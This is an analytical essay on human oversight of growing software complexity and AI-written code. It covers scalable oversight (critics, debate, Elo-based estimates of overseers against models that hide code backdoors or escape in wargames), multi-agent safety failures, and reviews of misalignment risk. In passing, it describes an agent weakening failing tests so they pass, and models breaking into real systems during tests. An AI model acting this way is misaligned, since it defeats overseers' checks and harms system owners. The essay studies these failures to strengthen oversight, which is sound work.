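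Tools can also become a burden. Tony Hoare, in *Sorcery or Science*, recalled that when a computer filled a room, programmers carried their whole manual in a pocket, on a piece of folded cardboard. Thirty years later they walked into a room lined with manuals. One programming style that aided understanding also scattered information around a program, and Bobrow and Stefik noted that some of their tools compensated for this.

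Yet the regress is not inevitable, because oversight suffers only if programs outgrow people's increased capacity to oversee them. Dijkstra's rule guards against this by telling programmers to attempt only what they can manage, a condition that does not come with a browser or a gauge. A team that follows the rule can become more ambitious only as fast as its methods improve.

People can break design rules, and they have good reasons to. A company that keeps its program small may lose customers to one that doesn't. The best-known attempt to resist this pressure was Oberon, a combined programming language and operating system that Niklaus Wirth, the creator of the language Pascal, built with Jürg Gutknecht at ETH Zurich in the late 1980s. Oberon was small enough for them to publish its source code in a book. Wirth (1995) concluded in *A Plea For Lean Software* that people should probably not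 build a system that no single person understands in considerable detail.

In a commentary on *A Plea For Lean Software*, Mark Bernstein remarks that this rule depends heavily on what "understood" means, and wonders whether Shakespeare understood *Hamlet*. For an operating system, the word can have a fairly practical meaning, which is that its author should be able to explain what each part does and predict what a change will affect. Wirth took this unusually far in 2013, when he published a new version of Oberon that ran on a simple processor he had designed himself, so that a reader could follow the explanation down into the hardware.

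Oberon escaped the regress in that its designers did not use their gains to build a system they could no longer explain. But it never seriously rivaled Windows or Unix commercially, and was used mostly in universities and by enthusiasts. Its small size may have been one reason. It also lacked the programs that customers already used, and a university had less reason than a company to sell it. Still, customers usually choose an operating system for what it can run, and very few will ever read its source code, so they notice little benefit from somebody else being able to understand it.

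The ideas from these small systems spread much more widely than the systems themselves. Smalltalk's windows and objects influenced the Macintosh and many later programming languages, and companies have used those languages to write programs that no individual could master. Google's language Go borrowed from Oberon. This is good evidence for the regress argument, since designers created these ideas to keep a whole system within one person's grasp and others used them to build larger systems. The original aim survives mainly in small communities such as permacomputing, a movement for more sustainable computing, whose wiki page *human scale* adopts Ingalls's standard.

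Limits seem to last better when they apply to one important part of a large system. The kernel of a proof checker has to stay small because people rely on it to check everything else, which gives users a reason to resist additions. Mathematicians can build millions of lines of proof on top without making the kernel harder to inspect. A bank might similarly keep the code that authorises payments short and simple while the rest of its software grows. This protects only what the small part controls, so the bank could still send customers statements they cannot understand.

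### Keeping AI-written code reviewable

Schwartz expected artificial intelligences to write programs one day, and to tolerate far more complexity than people can. An AI agent may therefore write code that it can easily extend but that is too tangled for a human reviewer to follow. Most of designers' proposals from 2025 and 2026 are meant to keep the work within the reviewer's limits rather than the agent's.

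The simplest approach is to make each change smaller. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the median set of changes had grown to 61 lines by April 2026. At that size, the shop's two thousand lines of refund code would arrive in about 33 pieces. A developer could read each piece in a sitting and, if refunds started to fail, more easily find the one responsible. But the developer would still have to read all two thousand lines. A fault can also involve two pieces, and 33 pieces form 528 pairs. Unless the pieces have clear boundaries, a reviewer may approve each one and miss such a fault.

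Another proposal is for the developer to review what the agent intends to do before it writes any code. In 2025 Amazon released Kiro, a code editor in which the agent can first write requirements, a design and a list of tasks for the developer to correct. GitHub's Spec Kit, from the same year, sets out similar stages. Both put the specification first, as Dijkstra and Rosenberg wanted. They also let developers review decisions in terms they are likely to know. Someone who knows the shop can object to the line "mark refunded orders as cancelled" on a page of the specification, but could easily overlook the same decision in two thousand lines of code.

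The plan may still leave out the important point, as any specification can. A long plan also recreates the original problem, because if the agent produces forty pages of requirements, the developer will be tempted to skim them as well.

Teams can also limit what an agent can change. They might let it edit the refund code but not the code for orders, privacy or payments, and require a person to approve any exception. The agent also should not be able to rewrite the tests used to check its work, since it could weaken a failing test until it passes. The computer can enforce these limits, so they don't depend on a reviewer's attention. They work best where designers have already divided the program as Parnas recommended. If the refund code is allowed to mark orders as cancelled, an agent confined to that code can still cause the loss of the customer's address.

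There is little direct evidence on how well these proposals work. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject far more of its plans than of its commands, and the few students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment who approved changes file by file understood their code better. These results are encouraging, but neither shows that a team would make fewer serious mistakes if it adopted the practice.

For a fair test, researchers would give similar teams the same agent and backlog of work, and randomly require some of them to use small changes, approved plans and protected code. They could plant faults within and between parts of the program, then return after six months to see which teams could still explain and repair their software. They would also have to record how much each team had built, in case the teams with the new rules used any gain in understanding to build larger programs.

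## Whether AI can help people oversee AI

Small changes, approved plans and protected code all reduce a reviewer's work. Another approach is to make the reviewer more capable. If one AI can write two thousand lines of refund code in half an hour, another could review them as quickly and report problems to the developer. People would still face more complexity, but they could oversee more of it.

Researchers call methods of this kind scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The difficulty is that the helper is also an AI, and a developer who can't judge the agent's code may be no better at judging another AI's report on it. The methods try to address this by leaving the person with a much easier question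 than the original.

### Three ways to check the refund code

The shop's lost addresses are a good test case. The developer has to decide whether to accept the refund code without knowing that the privacy routine deletes the address from every order the code cancels.

One method is for an AI helper to break the judgement into smaller ones. It replaces "Is this change safe?" with narrower questions, such as whether the customer gets the right amount, what stored information the change alters, and which other routines read that information. The change alters the order's status, which fourteen routines read. The helper checks what each routine does with a cancelled order and finds that one deletes the address. The developer only has to decide whether the shop still needs the address after a partial refund, and anyone who knows the shop can answer that.

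This assumes that the judgement divides into parts that someone can settle separately, and that the list of parts is complete. If nobody asks which routines read the status, the verdict may be wrong even if every answer is right. Small chances of error also add up, as they do in a large spreadsheet. If each of 40 answers has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is.

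A critic is an AI that looks for flaws. It might report that the refund code cancels the order and the privacy routine then deletes the address, and point to the lines responsible, so that the developer reads perhaps twenty lines instead of two thousand. Critics are useful if flaws are easy to recognise once pointed out, and easier to find than to hide. If a critic reports nothing, the code may be sound or the critic may have missed a flaw. False alarms are also a problem, because a developer who receives fifty warnings, of which three are real, still has a lot to read.

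It is unclear whether AI critics improve as quickly as the models whose answers they check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, who found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but that these models were also better critics.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The model in favour of accepting the refund code claims that the code affects only payments. Its opponent replies that the code also cancels the order, so the privacy routine will delete the customer's address. The first model answers that the routine spares any order with items still to send. They now disagree only about whether it does, and the judge decides after reading the line the opponent points to, where the routine checks only the order's status.

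Debate could greatly reduce how much a human judge has to check. Suppose the case for accepting the code rests on ten claims, each claim on ten smaller ones, and each of those on ten facts. Without debate, a judge who wanted to check everything would have to check 1,000 facts. In a debate, the opponent attacks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows one path and checks one fact.

Debate works only if refuting a false claim is easier than defending it. It can fail when a false argument has so many steps that the honest debater can't find the faulty one, even though they know the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites mathematical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate stays reliable despite such arguments.

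### The first experiments

Bowman and colleagues started with a simpler method than any of these, letting people chat with an unreliable language model while answering difficult questions. The people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. They must therefore have accepted enough of its good suggestions and rejected enough of its bad ones to benefit from using it.

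Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate with one consultant than with two debaters. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. Most people who use AI at work are in the weaker position of judging a single consultant, since one model gives them an answer and they decide whether to accept it.

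The same paper points out that people may also carry out a check incorrectly. Suppose a check passes a false claim 30 per cent of the time, and the person makes a mistake in another 10 per cent of cases. A false claim then has up to a 40 per cent chance of passing one check, but only about a 1 per cent chance of passing five if the checks are independent. They may not be independent, because a developer who misunderstands what "cancelled" means will probably make the same mistake in all five.

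### When the model outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. From the results they gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

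p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

O is the overseer's rating in the game and A is the opponent's. The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about one game in eleven if the opponent is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This let them estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general:

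| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is almost no oversight, even though it looks far better than the other results, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Engels and colleagues found debate promising for another reason, which is that on their main set of questions more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On one of the other question sets, ability made little difference to either side.

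The code game tests whether finding a flaw is easier than hiding one. Stronger models won more often as attackers, mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among working programs, the stronger models' faults were no harder to detect. That is mildly encouraging, but the faults were simple and often obvious to people. Faults in real software can involve several files.

The estimates in the table assume the best possible use of a chain, in which people trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer:

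| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

The chain makes success more than three times as likely, until extra links create more chances to fail than they remove. If overseers had no advantage at equal ability, a single link would succeed 1 per cent of the time and two links even less often. A chain of AI overseers therefore depends on finding tasks that give the overseer an advantage.

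These percentages are not forecasts. The models are now old and played their roles on instruction, and the researchers calculated the chains' results instead of running the chains. In a real chain, a mistake at one link might also make the next more likely to fail. A more dependable finding is that, in all four games, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap grew.

### Debate in 2026

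*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before a debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Chance alone would produce an improvement that large in about one in 36 such experiments. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The paper reports this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but the statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of a benefit. Weaker AI models did not improve as judges, which is a problem for any chain of oversight that relies on them.

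Judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, so an organisation could use confidence to decide which verdicts to check again. But the judges were still wrong more than two times in five. That error rate may be acceptable for ranking a model's answers in training, where many judgements are combined, but not for approving a payment system.

Some researchers think the contest adds to the difficulty, because the judge has to resist skilled persuasion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models instead work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can check. This would suit the refund code, where the answer depends on one line of the privacy routine. It would help less with a question such as whether the shop should offer refunds in nine currencies, which may have no single point to check.

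The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical and that it is too early to rank these methods for agents doing real work. It also says that checking a model's reasoning step by step has worked best in mathematics and programming, where each step often has a right answer.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

AI already finds real faults in software on a large scale, so the critic method is working here much as its supporters hoped. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important programs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of flaws language models found on one academic test rose from under 20 per cent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

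The people who had to act on the results could not keep up. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 possible flaws but had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand, and it named human validation as the bottleneck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a security company that tracks software flaws, compares two versions of Anthropic's public ledger:

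| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

The same review counted another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The ledger showed 5,087 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026), but VulnCheck thinks a bug inflated that number. At 15 fixes in eight weeks, maintainers would need almost fifty years to fix all 4,866.

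They are probably faster than that. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so it may miss recent repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can measure only the flaws in open-source software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own programs without appearing in the ledger. It considers part of VulnCheck's criticism justified and part a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and was openly sceptical of the project from the start. But the gap between thousands of reports and a few hundred fixes is probably too large for infrequent updates to explain fully.

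The quality of the reports depends on who judges them. Outside reviewers confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they examined, or 94.2 per cent. In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanning service, which VulnCheck says leaves more of the validation to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reviewed 25 of 34 published reports from the service. They had to read all 25 to determine that 19 weren't security flaws and the other six were low in severity. One project's results can't overturn the higher figure, and a rejected report may still describe a real but harmless bug.

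By Simon's criterion, a critic saves attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. Glasswing reads enormous amounts of code, but maintainers had not been checking most of it for security flaws, so its reports give them new work. That work is worth doing because the flaws already existed and attackers have AI too. Oversight also requires someone to fix what the critic finds, and even when AI writes the fix, a maintainer has to decide whether it is safe.

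AI review takes less of people's attention when few of the items reviewed need a response. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests and broken into real systems. A simple scan of about 481 million records picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. A person spending one minute on each of those would need over 70 working years. Claude reviewed them and identified four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

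The search was this wide because an earlier one, also run by AI, had covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of tests that had internet access too. The missed set contained the fourth incident. AI greatly increased how much Anthropic could examine, but its staff noticed the omission only because they were preparing records for an outside evaluator.

### Agents that leave safety to one another

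If one AI reviewer can miss something, adding more may not help. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

Researchers asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

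The researchers compared programs built by a single agent with programs built by a team, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. They ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

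Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and when they noticed that it was missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each agent kept to its assigned part, which is usually what users want, but none was responsible for the safety of the whole. The shop's address fault arises in the same way, between two parts that each work as described.

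Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control these behaviours directly. They also used an AI to identify these behaviours in the records, and told it beforehand how each run had turned out.

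Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap between teams and a single agent, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The best remedy was to give one agent responsibility for overall safety and permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required. This brought the teams close to the level of a single agent, or above it.

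The results were less clear when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility consistently helped explain the gap for only one model. So a company can't assume that a model whose teams are safe on one job will have safe teams on another. The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one. That assumption is easy to accept when the alternative is letting patients die, but harder to accept for trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree.

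The number of reviewers mattered less than whether one of them was responsible for the whole. Anyone who plans to use AI to oversee AI can check this without reading code, by asking which agent is responsible and whether it has the power to act.

### Safe because the models are still limited

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe, unnoticed faults in their aims. The report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from the models acting on bad aims was low.

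They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

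Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as fairly lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. With more access, they might have found the safeguards stronger or weaker. But their reasoning means the risk could rise with the next model even if the company's oversight stays just as good.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more of Anthropic's private data and covered a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If AI research speeds up, people will have less time to improve their oversight between one model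 and the next.

### Slowing down to a pace people can oversee

Another option is to let complexity grow more slowly. A software team can do this by accepting only as much code as it can review, and the companies that build the most capable models can do it by delaying their training or use.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies should slow down enough to build AI safely (Amodei, 2026). He considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states get ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the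 time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that delaying the training run by six weeks would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

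Amodei also proposed waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days. Lifland expects that continuing this would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by an estimated two months or so and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates come from a model of a process nobody has yet observed, and Lifland acknowledges that the uncertainty is large.

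The forecast measures time, while Anthropic's stated aim was a better-aligned and better-protected model. Six weeks of work on alignment could be worth far more than three days if it produces a method that later models can use. The essay commits the company to a higher standard, but outsiders can't judge the delay until they see what the extra weeks produced.

A single delay also helps only temporarily if complexity then grows at its old pace. Suppose the complexity that people must oversee grows by ten units a month and their capacity to oversee it grows by six, so the gap widens by four. If complexity stopped growing for six weeks, the gap would shrink by nine units, but it would return to its old size a little over two months after growth resumed. If the pause held complexity back by only three days, the benefit would last less than a week. To stop the gap from widening, people would have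 to limit the growth in complexity to six units a month or increase their capacity faster.

Lifland and colleagues therefore want to slow AI development much more than Amodei does. They think that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and they would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Without an agreement, a slowdown that long would let China overtake America, whose lead is much shorter. They would resume development only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing that lead. Much of their disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to learn to oversee very capable systems.

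Neither side has a good way to tell when people have learned enough. A company could plant faults in its agents' work and measure how many its human and AI reviewers catch, but the test would cover only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. If METR is right that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, a company could slow down for a year and still not know whether it was safe to speed up.
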